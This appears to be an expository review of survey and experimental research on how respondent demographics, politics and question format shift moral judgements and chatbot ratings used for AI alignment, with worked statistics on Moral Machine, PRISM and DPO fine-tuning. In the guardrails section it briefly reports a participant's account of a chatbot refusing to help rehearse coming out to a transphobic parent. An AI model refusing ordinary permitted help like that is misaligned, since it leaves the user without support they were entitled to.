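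These comparisons use *z-scores*, which measure how many standard deviations a country is from the average country. A negative score means that a country's AMCE is below average, but it is easy to mistake for an opposite preference. If the average country's AMCE for youth were 0.45 and the standard deviation between countries were 0.05, a country at 0.40 would have a z-score of −1 and would still strongly favour the young.

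The only hint of a reversal is in gender, where participants favoured women in "nearly all" countries. The exceptions may be due to chance. A country with 101 respondents contributes about 200 gender dilemmas, which gives its AMCE a standard error of about 0.07. If the true AMCE in such a country were 0.10, the estimate would still be negative about 8% of the time.

The differences in strength are related to culture and economic inequality. Countries that differed more from the United States culturally also tended to differ more from it in their Moral Machine preferences, with a correlation of 0.49. In countries with more economic inequality, respondents treated characters of high and low status more unequally. Respondents from collectivistic cultures, which place more emphasis on respect for older people, had a weaker preference for sparing the young. Awad and colleagues described the split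 between individualistic and collectivistic cultures as a possible obstacle to universal machine ethics, although these cultures differ in the strength of their preferences rather than the direction.

Differences in strength matter because preferences can conflict. In the researchers' example, a car could swerve onto one jaywalking teenager to save its three elderly passengers. Two countries may both favour the young and the larger group, but the one that cares more about youth may spare the teenager, while the one that cares more about numbers may spare the passengers.

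### A shared order in the trolley problem

The Moral Machine website also had a section with three classic dilemmas without driverless cars. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries by 70,000 participants* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) used this section to test whether countries rank the dilemmas in the same order.

In all three cases, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and a man can save them by doing something that kills one other person. In *Switch*, he can divert the boxcar to a side track where one person is standing. In *Loop*, the side track curves back towards the five, and the boxcar would reach them if the one person's body did not stop it. In *Footbridge*, he can push a large person off a bridge into the boxcar's path. The one death is a side effect in Switch but the means of saving the five in Footbridge, where the man must also use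 force against the victim. Philosophers and respondents have found Loop harder to classify.

Awad and colleagues surveyed at least 200 people in each of 42 countries. In every country, participants accepted the sacrifice most often in Switch, less often in Loop and least often in Footbridge. The country averages were 81%, 72% and 51%. An earlier project in 19 countries had found two exceptions, where participants accepted Loop slightly more often than Switch. Neither difference was significant, and the median sample in those two countries was only 39 people per scenario.

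Acceptance of each sacrifice varied much more. Participants in the United States accepted sacrifice far more often than participants in China or Japan. Acceptance tended to be higher in societies with greater *relational mobility*, which is how easily people can form new relationships and leave old ones. Across the 23 countries with data, the correlation was 0.67 for Switch and 0.64 for Footbridge. This may be because people who endorse such sacrifices seem less trustworthy to others, which does them more harm where lost friends are hard to replace.

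A shared order is only limited evidence that pooling countries' answers is safe. Countries agree that pushing the large person in Footbridge is worse than flipping the switch. But average approval for pushing was 51%, and countries varied substantially, so the majority almost certainly approved in some countries and disapproved in others. A developer who needs to know whether people think he should push cannot rely on their agreement that pushing is worse.

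The participants also resembled one another more than their countries' populations did. Among the roughly 20,000 who answered the demographic survey, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had been to college. Young, college-educated men in Turkey and Norway may agree with each other more often than Turks and Norwegians in general do.

The survey also affects how to interpret the political comparison in the main Moral Machine study. On a scale from 0 (progressive) to 100 (conservative), the trolley participants averaged 37. If visitors to the main experiment were similar, with a standard deviation of about 20 points, the "most conservative quarter" would start at around 50, the middle of the scale. Many in that group would then be moderates, and the comparison would be weaker evidence about committed conservatives.

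### Inequality and politics in the UK

Unlike the car crashes in the Moral Machine, inequality is an issue on which political parties take positions, so it would be striking if left and right agreed about it. For *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) recruited 300 people in the UK through Prolific, with quotas for age, sex and party. They set the party quota because they expected ideology to shape attitudes to inequality.

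Participants read about five lives, from someone who loves their job, sees family often and exercises almost every day to someone who cannot work, always feels lonely and struggles to pay the bills. They then acted as policymakers choosing between two policies. One gave everyone the same life, and the other gave some people a better life and the rest a worse one. They knew that the policy would apply to them too, but not whether they would gain or lose. If a participant refused the unequal policy when half the people would lose, the researchers lowered that share step by step, to as little as one in a million, until the participant accepted.

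Cooper and colleagues found that 87% of participants were averse to inequality in choices that did not involve death. They measured politics by asking participants which party they would vote for and by adding up their answers to five questions about economic and social issues. Among the 272 people who had completed the relevant choices, scores on the five questions were not significantly correlated with tolerance of inequality (correlation −0.05, p = 0.44). No party's voters differed significantly from everyone else on this measure.

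The word "unrelated" in the title is too strong for these results. With 272 people, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.17 to +0.07. A study of this size would miss a true correlation of 0.10 in either direction about 62% of the time, and would have an 80% chance of detecting one of 0.17. Differences involving small parties are even harder to detect. Only 37 of the people recruited supported Reform UK, a party to the right of the Conservatives. If 87% of other voters were averse to inequality, the share among Reform voters would have to be about 17 points lower for a study of this size to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

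The data are much better at ruling out a reversal between left and right than a difference in strength. The edge of the confidence interval is a correlation of 0.17. If attitudes follow a bell curve and 87% of all participants are averse to inequality, that correlation would mean about 90% are averse in one political half of the sample and 84% in the other. A sample of 300 is therefore enough to support a shared direction here, but too small to show that left and right are equally averse.

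Most of the variation was between people with similar politics, so two groups with nearly identical averages can each contain people who disagree sharply. The median participant accepted the unequal policy only if no more than about one person in five would lose. For the middle half of participants, this limit ranged from just over one in three to about one in fifteen. Even a correlation of 0.17 with politics would explain only 3% of this variation.

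### Individuals who disagree within the same group

Group averages are weak evidence of whether individuals share a direction. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) modelled each person separately in four datasets. In the first, people chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. In the second, 19 people connected with the charity 412 Food Rescue chose which organisation should get a food donation. The other two were the Moral Machine and Community Alignment, a collection of chatbot comparisons that Zhang and colleagues released.

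Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to every feature of the options. A positive weight on "years waiting", for example, means the person tends to favour the patient who has waited longer. In decisions about kidneys and food donations, people largely agreed on the sign of these weights and differed mainly in their size. In the Moral Machine and Community Alignment, many people had positive weights and many others had negative weights on the same feature.

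| Dataset | Comparisons per person | New choices predicted correctly | Signs of individual weights | Average majority margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 480 | 87.8% | Largely shared | 0.66 |
| Food rescue | 45 | 79.5% | Largely shared | 0.52 |
| Community Alignment | 57 | 74.5% | Often opposite | 0.60 |
| Moral Machine | 69 | 60.1% | Often opposite | 0.41 |

At first sight, the Moral Machine result contradicts the finding that no trait split respondents into opposing groups. An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose everyone has a favoured sex and spares it in 80% of gender dilemmas, which gives each person an AMCE of +0.60 or −0.60 for sparing women. If 65% of women and 55% of men favour women, the averages are

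women: 0.65 × 0.60 − 0.35 × 0.60 = +0.18

men: 0.55 × 0.60 − 0.45 × 0.60 = +0.06

Both sexes favour sparing women on average, with a gap of 0.12, yet 35% of the women and 45% of the men have the opposite preference. Comparing men with women cannot reveal this disagreement because it exists within both groups. Comparing conservatives with liberals would not reveal it either, unless politics predicted which preference a person had.

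Some of the opposite signs in the Moral Machine data are probably noise. The individual Moral Machine models scored 1.005 on log loss, a measure that penalises confident mistakes and on which lower is better. That is worse than the 0.69 scored by giving each option a 50% chance. The models estimated weights for 20 types of character from an average of 69 choices, and the weights did not cover whether pedestrians were crossing legally or whether the car had to swerve. Wojtowicz and colleagues also split each person's choices in half at random and used each half to calculate how much every participant's answers would help or harm the others. The two sets of results correlated at 0.90 for the kidney data but only 0.08 for the Moral Machine.

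The Community Alignment models are more trustworthy. They had a log loss of 0.51 and predicted about three quarters of new choices, so at least some of the opposite preferences among those 2,387 people are probably real. It is reasonable to think that individuals in the Moral Machine disagree about direction, but the data do not show how many do.

The last column of the table gives the majority's average lead over the minority on decisions in each dataset. A lead of 0.60 corresponds to a vote of 80% to 20%. The lead was smaller for food donations than for chatbot replies, even though the food-rescue participants mostly agreed on the direction of each feature. The comparison is rough with 19 participants, but the result makes sense because two people may both want food to go to poorer areas and to places nearby, but disagree about whether to send it to a poor area far away or a richer one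 nearby.

Hidden splits also make agreement between groups easier to reverse. If a different recruitment method produced a sample in which only 45% of men favoured sparing women, the men's average in the example would fall from +0.06 to −0.06, and men and women would favour opposite options.

### Which questions favour a shared direction

A strong pooled preference is the best protection against a reversal. Two groups of equal size whose AMCEs are 0.20 apart can favour opposite options only if the pooled AMCE is below 0.10. In the Moral Machine, a gap of that size could reverse the preference for staying on course (0.06) in one group, but not the preference for the young (0.49). The known exceptions fit this pattern. The preference for women, which was absent in a few countries, was the third weakest of the nine. The preference for pedestrians over passengers was the second weakest, and the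 only one whose direction or rank changed when Awad and colleagues reweighted their US respondents to match the census.

Pooled preferences tend to be strong where hardly anyone would defend the opposite. Few people think that a car should kill more people rather than fewer, or that a kidney should go to the patient who will gain fewer years of life from it. On such questions, groups can differ only in how much they care. But when a chatbot must choose between a reply with traditional values and one with secular values, each side has committed supporters, and the pooled preference depends on how many supporters of each side are in the sample.

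Several of the studies that support the view asked questions on which agreement was likely. Before the 42-country study began, researchers had found the preference for Switch over Footbridge in at least 30 countries. Organ allocation and food rescue use criteria such as need and benefit, which most people accept as relevant. Few people anywhere oppose two of the three strongest Moral Machine preferences, sparing humans and sparing more lives. The Moral Machine also gave respondents no way to say that the car should ignore gender or status.

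Awad and colleagues did include gender, fitness and social status, on which people could plausibly disagree, and Cooper and colleagues chose inequality expecting politics to matter. But Cooper and colleagues asked about inequality in life satisfaction, not about taxes or benefits, so participants could not simply repeat their party's position. None of these studies tested a question on which conservatives and liberals are known to hold opposing views, such as what a chatbot should tell a user who asks whether abortion is wrong. The studies' agreement is good evidence about saving lives and sharing scarce goods, but weak evidence about the political and religious questions that people also put to AI systems.

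## The view that the choice of respondents changes the result

Studies of how people rate chatbots' replies, including replies about politics and religion, offer better evidence that the choice of respondents matters in practice. Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks.

### Which chatbot a panel would pick

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk to chatbots and rate the replies. They recruited English speakers through Prolific in late 2023, including UK and US samples of about 300 people each that roughly matched the census on age, ethnicity and gender. Each participant held two conversations on any subject, two on something that reflected their values and two on something controversial in their community. Up to four of 21 language models answered each opening message, and the participant rated each answer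 on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100.

The topics people raised varied with their backgrounds. Kirk and colleagues sorted the opening messages into 22 topics and estimated how well gender, age, ethnicity, religion and region of birth predicted each one. 11% of the coefficients were significant at the 1% level, where chance alone would produce about 1%. For example, people born in the United States asked about abortion more often than people from any other region. A model can therefore score badly with a group because its members dislike its answers or because they ask harder questions. To reduce this problem, the team ranked the models on a subset of 1,246 people with equal numbers of each type of conversation.

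The ranking still changed with the respondents. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than overall. A small Llama model from Meta dropped seven places among those in Asia, and Mistral 7B gained seven among those in Africa. Some of this movement is probably chance. When the researchers repeatedly drew 100 people at random, the top ten models had fairly similar scores, so a small change in scores could move a model several places. Only about 900 participants were outside the UK and US samples, so the regional groups cannot have been very large, and a shift of seven places is weak evidence that people in Africa or Asia want something different from a chatbot.

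Kirk and colleagues also measured how people with no say would fare if a small panel picked one chatbot for everybody. Some panels contained 10, 20, 50 or 100 people drawn at random from the representative sample, and others contained 100 people who were all male, all white or all aged 45 or over. Each panel chose the model its members rated highest on average. The researchers then calculated how well that model served the whole population, and how well it served non-male, non-white and younger people.

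Smaller panels were more likely to pick a model that people in general rated poorly. In the United States, all-male panels also served the population worse than mixed panels of the same size, which were at least as likely to reach any given level of satisfaction. Panels drawn from a single group generally left people outside that group worse off.

The all-white panels produced a less obvious result. They appeared to serve the US population slightly better on average than representative panels did, but they served non-white people worse. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that 30% of a population is non-white, that white people prefer model A to model B by 2 points on average, and that non-white people prefer B by 1 point. The population prefers A by

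0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.1 points

If individual preferences have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average of a 100-person panel has a standard error of 2 points. An all-white panel then picks model A about 84% of the time, and a representative panel picks it about 71% of the time. The all-white panel gives a better result for the population on average because it picks the majority's favourite more often. But non-white people get the model they prefer only 16% of the time with the all-white panel, compared with 29% with the representative one.

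The experiment may overstate the harm of exclusion if the panel members' own ratings also counted towards the welfare figures. A mixed panel of 100 would make up about a third of a 300-person sample, so it would partly be choosing for itself, whereas an all-male panel has no members in the non-male group. Even the best choice left many people dissatisfied, since the most popular model in the US sample had only a 45% chance of receiving a participant's top rating when shown with up to three others.

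PRISM also cannot show whether a more conservative panel would have picked a different model. Its demographic questions covered religion, ethnicity and education but not political views, the trait that matters most for many disputes about chatbots.

### How different groups rated the same replies

Ali and colleagues did record politics, and they avoided the problem of people asking different questions by having each of their 1,095 US and German participants rate five replies drawn at random from the same pool of 1,761. All the prompts concerned gender. An uncensored model wrote the replies with either no instruction or one of four: answer as a Republican voter, answer as a believer in patriarchy, focus on empathy, or focus on promoting equality. Participants rated each reply on five qualities, which produced 27,375 ratings.

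The five qualities were toxicity, stereotypical bias, helpfulness, emotional awareness and sensitivity. *Emotional awareness* meant that the reply correctly identified and considered the user's emotions, and *sensitivity* meant that it was thoughtful, encouraging and open.

The researchers analysed the ratings with a *cumulative link mixed model*, a regression for ordered answers. They first merged the five-point scale into "disagree", "neutral" and "agree". The model then has this form:

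log odds of a rating above cut-off k = group effects + participant effect + context effect − θₖ

The odds are the probability of a rating above the cut-off divided by the probability of a rating at or below it. The constants θₖ mark the two cut-offs, one between disagree and neutral and one between neutral and agree. The participant effect allows for people who rate everything highly, and the context effect allows for differences between the conditions that produced the replies. The model estimates the effects of country, gender, age, politics and ethnicity together, so the estimate for conservatives compares them with liberals of the same country, gender, age and ethnicity.

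The table gives the results as odds ratios. A value of 1 means no difference, and a value above 1 means the first group was more likely to say the reply had the quality.

| Quality | Conservatives compared with liberals | Men compared with women | Black compared with White participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.94 (p = 0.50) | 0.82 (p = 0.002) | 1.02 (p = 0.88) |
| Stereotypical bias | 1.04 (p = 0.67) | 0.79 (p < 0.001) | 1.00 (p = 0.98) |
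| Helpfulness | 1.00 (p = 0.97) | 1.07 (p = 0.35) | 1.11 (p = 0.37) |
| Sensitivity | 1.28 (p = 0.006) | 1.07 (p = 0.29) | 1.58 (p < 0.001) |
| Emotional awareness | 1.27 (p = 0.010) | 1.01 (p = 0.86) | 1.44 (p = 0.001) |

Conservatives found the replies more sensitive and more emotionally aware than liberals did, but politics had no significant effect on the other three qualities. Men found the replies less toxic and less stereotyped than women did. Black and White participants also differed in how sensitive and emotionally aware they found the replies, and these gaps were larger than those between conservatives and liberals. Americans and Germans did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities.

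The paper's abstract reports that conservatives' ratings of emotional awareness were 27.9% higher than liberals', but the main text gives 27.9% for sensitivity and 27% for emotional awareness. The regression tables confirm the main text's figures, with odds ratios of 1.279 for sensitivity and 1.271 for emotional awareness. The abstract therefore mistakenly gives the sensitivity figure for emotional awareness.

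More confusingly, these percentages describe odds rather than ratings. If 50% of liberals agree that a reply is emotionally aware, an odds ratio of 1.271 implies that 56% of comparable conservatives agree, a gap of 6 percentage points. Similarly, the finding that men rated replies "18% less toxic" means that if 40% of women call a reply toxic, about 35% of men do.

Gaps of this size rarely change the majority answer. Most conservatives would agree that a reply was emotionally aware while most liberals disagreed only if between 44% and 50% of liberals agreed. For those replies, the overall verdict would change once the sample included enough conservatives. For most others, a more conservative sample would raise the average rating slightly without changing the verdict.

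The political results are also the least secure of the significant ones. The regressions contain 70 comparisons between groups, of which three or four should reach significance by chance. Seven did, and the two for conservatives have the highest p-values of the seven. Neither would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. But centrists fell between liberals and conservatives on both qualities, as one would expect if politics affected the ratings.

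Liberals and conservatives may still disagree about toxicity, even though the study found no significant difference between them. The published estimate and p-value imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.79 to 1.12 for the odds ratio. That range includes 0.82, the odds ratio for the significant difference between men and women. Politics could therefore affect judgements of toxicity as much as gender does, and a study with only 208 conservatives could easily miss an effect of that size.

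### From ratings to trained models

Small differences in ratings could still matter if training preserves or magnifies them. Ali and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning seven open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on ratings from one group at a time. The liberal and conservative versions used equal numbers of emotional awareness ratings, so the liberal version did not get more training data even though the sample included more liberals. The 208 conservatives rated five replies each, so each set contained at most 1,040 ratings.

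The training method was *direct preference optimisation*, which uses pairs of replies, one rated higher than the other. It adjusts the model to minimise

loss = −log σ(s⁺ − s⁻)

Here s⁺ measures how much more likely the model is to write the higher-rated reply than it was before training, and s⁻ measures the same for the lower-rated reply. The function σ turns the difference between them into a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls as training makes the higher-rated reply more likely relative to the lower-rated one.

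Another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, then judged whether each new reply was emotionally aware (1) or not (0). Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on average than those trained on conservatives' ratings (p = 0.010), which means about five more replies in every hundred counted as emotionally aware. The gap between models trained on White and Black participants' ratings was 0.046. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower than those trained on men's.

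The five-point gap between the liberal and conservative versions is substantial for this kind of training. Fine-tuning on everybody's ratings of emotional awareness raised the score by only 0.083 over the original models, and the gap was more than half that gain. The gender gap in toxicity was much smaller by the same standard, about a seventh of the 0.243 reduction from training on everybody's ratings.

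It is less clear that the gap reflects a difference in values. Conservatives gave replies higher ratings for emotional awareness, but that alone cannot explain why the models trained on their ratings scored lower. If conservatives had rated every reply a little higher, the same reply would still have had the higher rating in each pair, and the training would have been the same. Either the two groups ranked some replies differently, or the gap came from something else, such as noise in the ratings or the particular replies each group happened to see.

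Noise is a serious possibility because members of the same group often disagreed. The researchers measured agreement on toxicity with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.33 among conservatives, 0.39 among liberals, 0.38 among both men and women, 0.35 among White participants and 0.44 among Black participants. If conservatives disagreed as much about emotional awareness, their ratings would have given the models a weaker signal to learn from. This explanation fits the ethnic comparison less well, because Black participants agreed more on toxicity than White participants did, yet the models trained on their ratings also scored lower on emotional awareness.

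All seven models learned from the same small groups of people, so repeating the experiment on each model does not rule out chance differences between the raters. The p-value shows that the gap was consistent across models, not that another 208 conservatives would have produced it. Training models on two random halves of the liberals would be a useful control. If those models also differed by four or five points, chance differences between raters could explain the gap between liberals and conservatives without any effect of politics.

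Calling the liberal version "improved" also depends on a standard of emotional awareness. The study used GPT-4o-mini's judgement, which agreed with two human experts on 85% of 50 sampled replies. Random errors in its judgements would make a real gap look smaller, but if its standard matched liberals' idea of emotional awareness, its judgements would favour the models trained on liberals' ratings. A conservative user might find the other version more considerate. The experiment would have been more informative if liberals and conservatives had rated both versions' replies without knowing which was which.

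The subject matter limits the findings too. Left and right often disagree about gender, so the political gap might be smaller for questions about careers or illness. The gap might also depend on the instructions used to generate the replies. Conservatives may have rated replies in the voice of a Republican voter as more emotionally aware than liberals did, but judged the rest similarly. The regression estimates one political effect across all the replies, so it cannot show whether that effect varies with the instructions.

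Some technical choices had larger effects than the composition of the sample. When raters disagreed about toxicity, training on every rating reduced the models' toxicity by 0.242, while training on only the majority's verdict reduced it by 0.158. The difference of 0.084 is more than twice the gap between training on women's and men's ratings. It does not seem to come only from having more data, because averaging the ratings, which also leaves one value per reply, reduced toxicity by 0.229. A developer who recruits a balanced sample and then takes majority votes may lose much of what the minority contributed.

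### Opposed wishes about values and guardrails

Few people want a chatbot to be toxic, but many want it to express values that other people reject.

Before building the Community Alignment dataset, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people, using a nationally representative sample of 3,000 in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose one of four replies to each. Most sets of replies varied on one of two dimensions from research on global values. The first runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The second runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasise individual autonomy. The team scored a traditional or survival reply as 0, a balanced one as 0.5 and a secular or self-expression one as 1, then averaged each person's scores.

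People's scores varied widely within every country, although most were near the middle. The two dimensions explained little of the variation between countries. For these prompts, replacing some Italians in a sample with Brazilians would probably change the average less than replacing traditional Italians with secular ones. A sample with the right number of people from each country could therefore still be badly unbalanced on the values that determine which reply people prefer.

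The spread of scores overstates how much people differ, because each score rests on few choices. Participants saw about 14 prompts on the two dimensions combined, or about seven on each if the prompts were evenly divided. If everyone picked at random among the traditional, balanced and secular replies, their scores would average 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.15, which would also produce a cluster around the middle with some people on either side. Wojtowicz and colleagues' analysis of the later Community Alignment dataset is better evidence that some people really want opposite things.

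People also disagree about *guardrails*, the restrictions that make a chatbot refuse a request, add a warning or avoid a subject. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed what the 1,500 PRISM participants said, in their own words, about how an AI model should behave. A researcher coded which values they asked for or rejected. Guardrails were mentioned by 162 participants (11%), of whom 106 wanted them, 38 rejected them and 18 had mixed views. Supporters wanted to prevent harm, while opponents complained of "censorship" and "political correctness". One participant described a chatbot refusing to help them rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent.

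This shows opposite preferences more clearly than the ratings of emotional awareness do, but between individuals rather than groups. The objections sound political, but PRISM didn't measure participants' politics, so it can't test this. Among people who mentioned guardrails, men were about 26 percentage points less likely than others to support them clearly. That result was significant only when the researchers counted mixed answers as negative, and it disappeared when they left out the 18 mixed answers. Even if the difference is real, a majority of both groups may have clearly supported guardrails. If half of the 162 people were men, a gap of 26 points around the overall figure of 65% would mean that 52% of the men and 78% of the others did.

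The figures are also a poor guide to what most people want, since 89% of participants did not mention guardrails. They may have had no opinion or taken guardrails for granted. The coding adds uncertainty because two human coders agreed only moderately across all the values, with a kappa of 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The study also does not provide confirmation from an independent sample, because its participants are the same people who rated the chatbots in PRISM.

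Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, asked 1,756 people in the United States and 1,800 in Germany how far they supported adjusting an AI system's output for four purposes: accuracy, safety, reducing bias and promoting "aspirational imaginaries". Promoting aspirational imaginaries means portraying the world as it should be instead of as it is. For example, an image generator might show equal numbers of men and women on a company board, even if most real boards have more men.

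Americans were more supportive of all four purposes. In both countries, accuracy and safety had the most support, while reducing bias and promoting an ideal had less, particularly in Germany. The countries therefore differed mainly in how strongly they supported each purpose, as in much of the Moral Machine data. For aspirational portrayals, political ideology mattered more in the United States than in Germany. Experience with AI and support for free speech explained more of the variation in Germany. A sample with too many frequent AI users could therefore misrepresent German opinion even if it were politically balanced.

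The national difference can be reconciled with Ali and colleagues' finding that Americans and Germans rated replies alike. People can agree that a particular reply is biased and still disagree about whether a developer should intervene to prevent such replies, and Ali and colleagues asked only about bias in particular replies. Their participants also all used one online platform, so they may resemble one another more than Americans and Germans in general do.

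### The people a model is scored against

Sample composition also matters when researchers only test a model. They often compare the model's judgements of short moral stories, or vignettes, with those of a *human baseline*, the people who judged the same stories.

In an invented vignette, a nurse lies to a dying patient about his chances of recovery. The model judges the lie wrong, as do 70% of conservatives and 40% of liberals. If 26% of the baseline is conservative, the share of people who agree with the model is

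0.26 × 0.70 + 0.74 × 0.40 = 0.48

If 56% is conservative, the share is

0.56 × 0.70 + 0.44 × 0.40 = 0.57

If a test counts the majority's answer as correct, the model's answer would be marked wrong with the first baseline and right with the second. A model that rated the lie acceptable would receive the opposite marks, so the two models could swap places in a ranking. If the two baselines had different majority answers in this way on 10 of a test's 100 vignettes, and the first model rated the act wrong in all ten, it would score 10 points higher with the more conservative baseline.

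The effect of the choice of respondents depends on the scoring method. Suppose that conservatives judge every act one point more severely than liberals on a seven-point scale. Raising the share of conservatives in the sample from 26% to 56% would increase every human average by 0.3 points. The correlation between the model's ratings and the human averages would not change, because the acts would keep the same order and spacing. But the average distance between the model's ratings and the human averages could change, so a severe model would look more human when compared with the more conservative sample.

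Zhang and colleagues compared people with 21 models. In English, nearly all the models' replies leaned towards secular and self-expression values. Only 41% of the people matched or exceeded the lowest model score on each of the two dimensions. If most of the people had been secular and individualistic, that figure would have been much higher, and the same models would have appeared to represent the public well. Some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented replies when tested in Hindi.

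Rankings of chatbots based on people's votes have the same problem. Kirk and colleagues applied their ranking method to data from Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers compare models. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than in Chatbot Arena, and some open models did significantly better. These differences cannot be attributed to the respondents alone, because Chatbot Arena's users asked more about coding and other practical tasks, while PRISM encouraged participants to discuss values and controversies. PRISM's system prompts also told the models to keep answers to 50 words or fewer.

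A small baseline can give the wrong answer even when its members are drawn at random from the population. One recent test of models' behaviour used ten people per scenario. If 55% of the population considers an act wrong, a random group of ten will have a majority for the opposite view about 26% of the time and will split evenly another 23% of the time. The group's majority would therefore match the population's only about half the time.

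## The view that question format and timing produce much of the difference

A survey measures the gap between conservatives' and liberals' answers to particular questions on a particular date. Different wording or a later date might produce a smaller gap or reverse it. Researchers who stress this accept that groups can differ, but they suspect that some reported differences come from the questions rather than the respondents.

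### Moral foundations and political ideology

Much of the dispute concerns *moral foundations theory*, developed by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues. According to the theory, moral judgements arise from quick intuitions about five concerns, or foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Upbringing and culture affect how much weight a person gives each one. The theory's best-known claim is that liberals rely mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives give similar weight to all five.

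Most of the evidence comes from the 30-item Moral Foundations Questionnaire. In half of the items, people rate how relevant considerations such as "whether or not someone did something disgusting" are to their moral judgements. In the other half, they say how strongly they agree with claims, such as that every child should learn to respect authority.

*Moral foundations and political orientation* (Kivikangas, Fernández-Castilla and colleagues, 2021) combined results from 33,804 people in independent samples and 192,870 users of YourMorals.org, a website where people choose to take the questionnaire. Liberals scored higher on care and fairness, and conservatives scored higher on loyalty, authority and sanctity. *Moral foundations, political identity and culture outside the USA* (Castilla-Estévez, 2026) found correlations of similar size in 46 studies covering 96,851 people, though they were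 weaker in more traditional and group-oriented cultures.

The size of the political gap depends partly on who answers. Young (2021) explains in *Do liberals and conservatives really have different moral foundations?* that the effects on the YourMorals site were about double those in the independent samples, probably because the site attracts people with a special interest in the subject and more extreme views. Among Black Americans, conservatism was only very weakly linked to authority and sanctity. Conservative women cared about harm to others roughly as much as liberal women did, so the political gap on care came from men.

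### Comparing concrete violations

The questionnaire asks people to describe their own principles, although the theory is about intuitions that people cannot observe in themselves. In *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Very Similar Sets of Foundations*, Blumenau and Lauderdale (2025) therefore asked respondents to judge specific acts. They used short descriptions of 74 wrongful acts, each violating one foundation. Respondents compared the acts in pairs and said which was worse or that the two were about the same. In one pair, a man lies about how many days he has taken off work, and another man punishes his dog by leaving it out in the rain.

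The polling company YouGov asked 1,598 people in the UK and 2,375 in the United States to compare six such pairs each. In a second experiment, 2,321 Americans compared pairs of items from the questionnaire in the same way. Both experiments used national samples with demographic weights, so a difference in results is more likely to come from the items than from the respondents.

Blumenau and Lauderdale analysed the answers with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives every act a severity score. Leaving aside the "about the same" answers, it has this form:

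log odds of judging act A worse than act B = severity of A − severity of B

If A scores one point higher than B, the odds are about 2.7 to 1, so 73% of respondents would call A worse. The researchers estimated separate scores for people on the left and right, then calculated the correlation between the two sets. A correlation of 1 means the scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

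| Groups compared | Concrete acts, UK | Concrete acts, US | Questionnaire items, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left and right | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.37 |
| Strongly left and strongly right | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.05 |

Trump and Biden voters also agreed closely about the concrete acts, with a correlation of 0.95. The questionnaire estimates are much less certain, partly because there were only 30 items. The 95% interval around 0.37 runs from −0.02 to 0.68.

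The correlations overstate the contrast because they depend on how much the items differ from one another. If left and right disagreed about each item by the same typical amount in both experiments, the disagreement would barely change the order of acts that range from trivial to appalling, but it could completely reorder principles that all seem fairly important. If each side's own departures from the shared view had a standard deviation of 0.3, the correlation would be 0.92 with a standard deviation of 1 in the shared severity scores, but only 0.41 with a standard deviation of 0.25. The concrete acts did vary far more in severity than the questionnaire items varied in importance.

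But the ideological gaps were also smaller when people compared concrete acts than in the questionnaire. Ideology was more weakly related to judgements about care and authority, and almost unrelated to judgements about fairness and sanctity. Only the gap on loyalty was about as large. At every point on the political scale, people on average judged violations of care, fairness and sanctity to be worse than violations of loyalty or authority.

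In *Competing moral minds?*, Johnston, Ciuk and Lopez (2025) reached a similar conclusion from six tests with US adults. All six showed smaller moral differences between left and right than the questionnaire does.

The result is limited because the descriptions of acts deliberately avoid political content. Blumenau and Lauderdale defend this choice by arguing that people's views on a subject like abortion may come from their party rather than from moral intuition. That is a good reason if the aim is to test a theory of intuition, but it matters less to a developer deciding how a chatbot should discuss abortion, who has to deal with the disagreement whatever its source.

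### The group that a question mentions

A question about respect for authority may also measure what people think of the authorities they have in mind. If most people picture police officers and generals, conservatives may score higher because they like those authorities more, even if they value obedience no more than liberals do.

In *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values*, Voelkel and Brandt (2018) tested this in two experiments with Americans from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In the first, 542 people answered either the original questionnaire or a version that named one group in every item, which was liberals, conservatives or middle-class people. An item about justice, for example, became one about justice for liberals. In the second, 416 people used a five-point scale to rate how wrong 30 concrete acts were.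 Some read about a student calling her professor a fool, while others read the same story with a liberal or conservative professor.

The researchers assigned the versions at random, so the groups answering them differed only by chance. The table shows how much the average rating changed with each step towards the conservative end of a seven-point political scale. A positive number means conservatives scored higher, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

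| Foundation | Questionnaire: liberals named | Questionnaire: original | Questionnaire: conservatives named | Acts: liberals named | Acts: original | Acts: conservatives named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | −0.06* | −0.06* | −0.06* | −0.08* | +0.03 | +0.16* |
| Fairness | −0.23* | −0.10* | −0.04 | −0.04 | +0.07* | +0.06 |
| Loyalty | −0.10* | +0.22* | +0.26* | +0.04 | +0.26* | +0.26* |
| Authority | −0.06 | +0.27* | +0.32* | −0.05 | +0.16* | +0.20* |
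| Sanctity | +0.05 | +0.34* | +0.30* | +0.13* | +0.23* | +0.24* |

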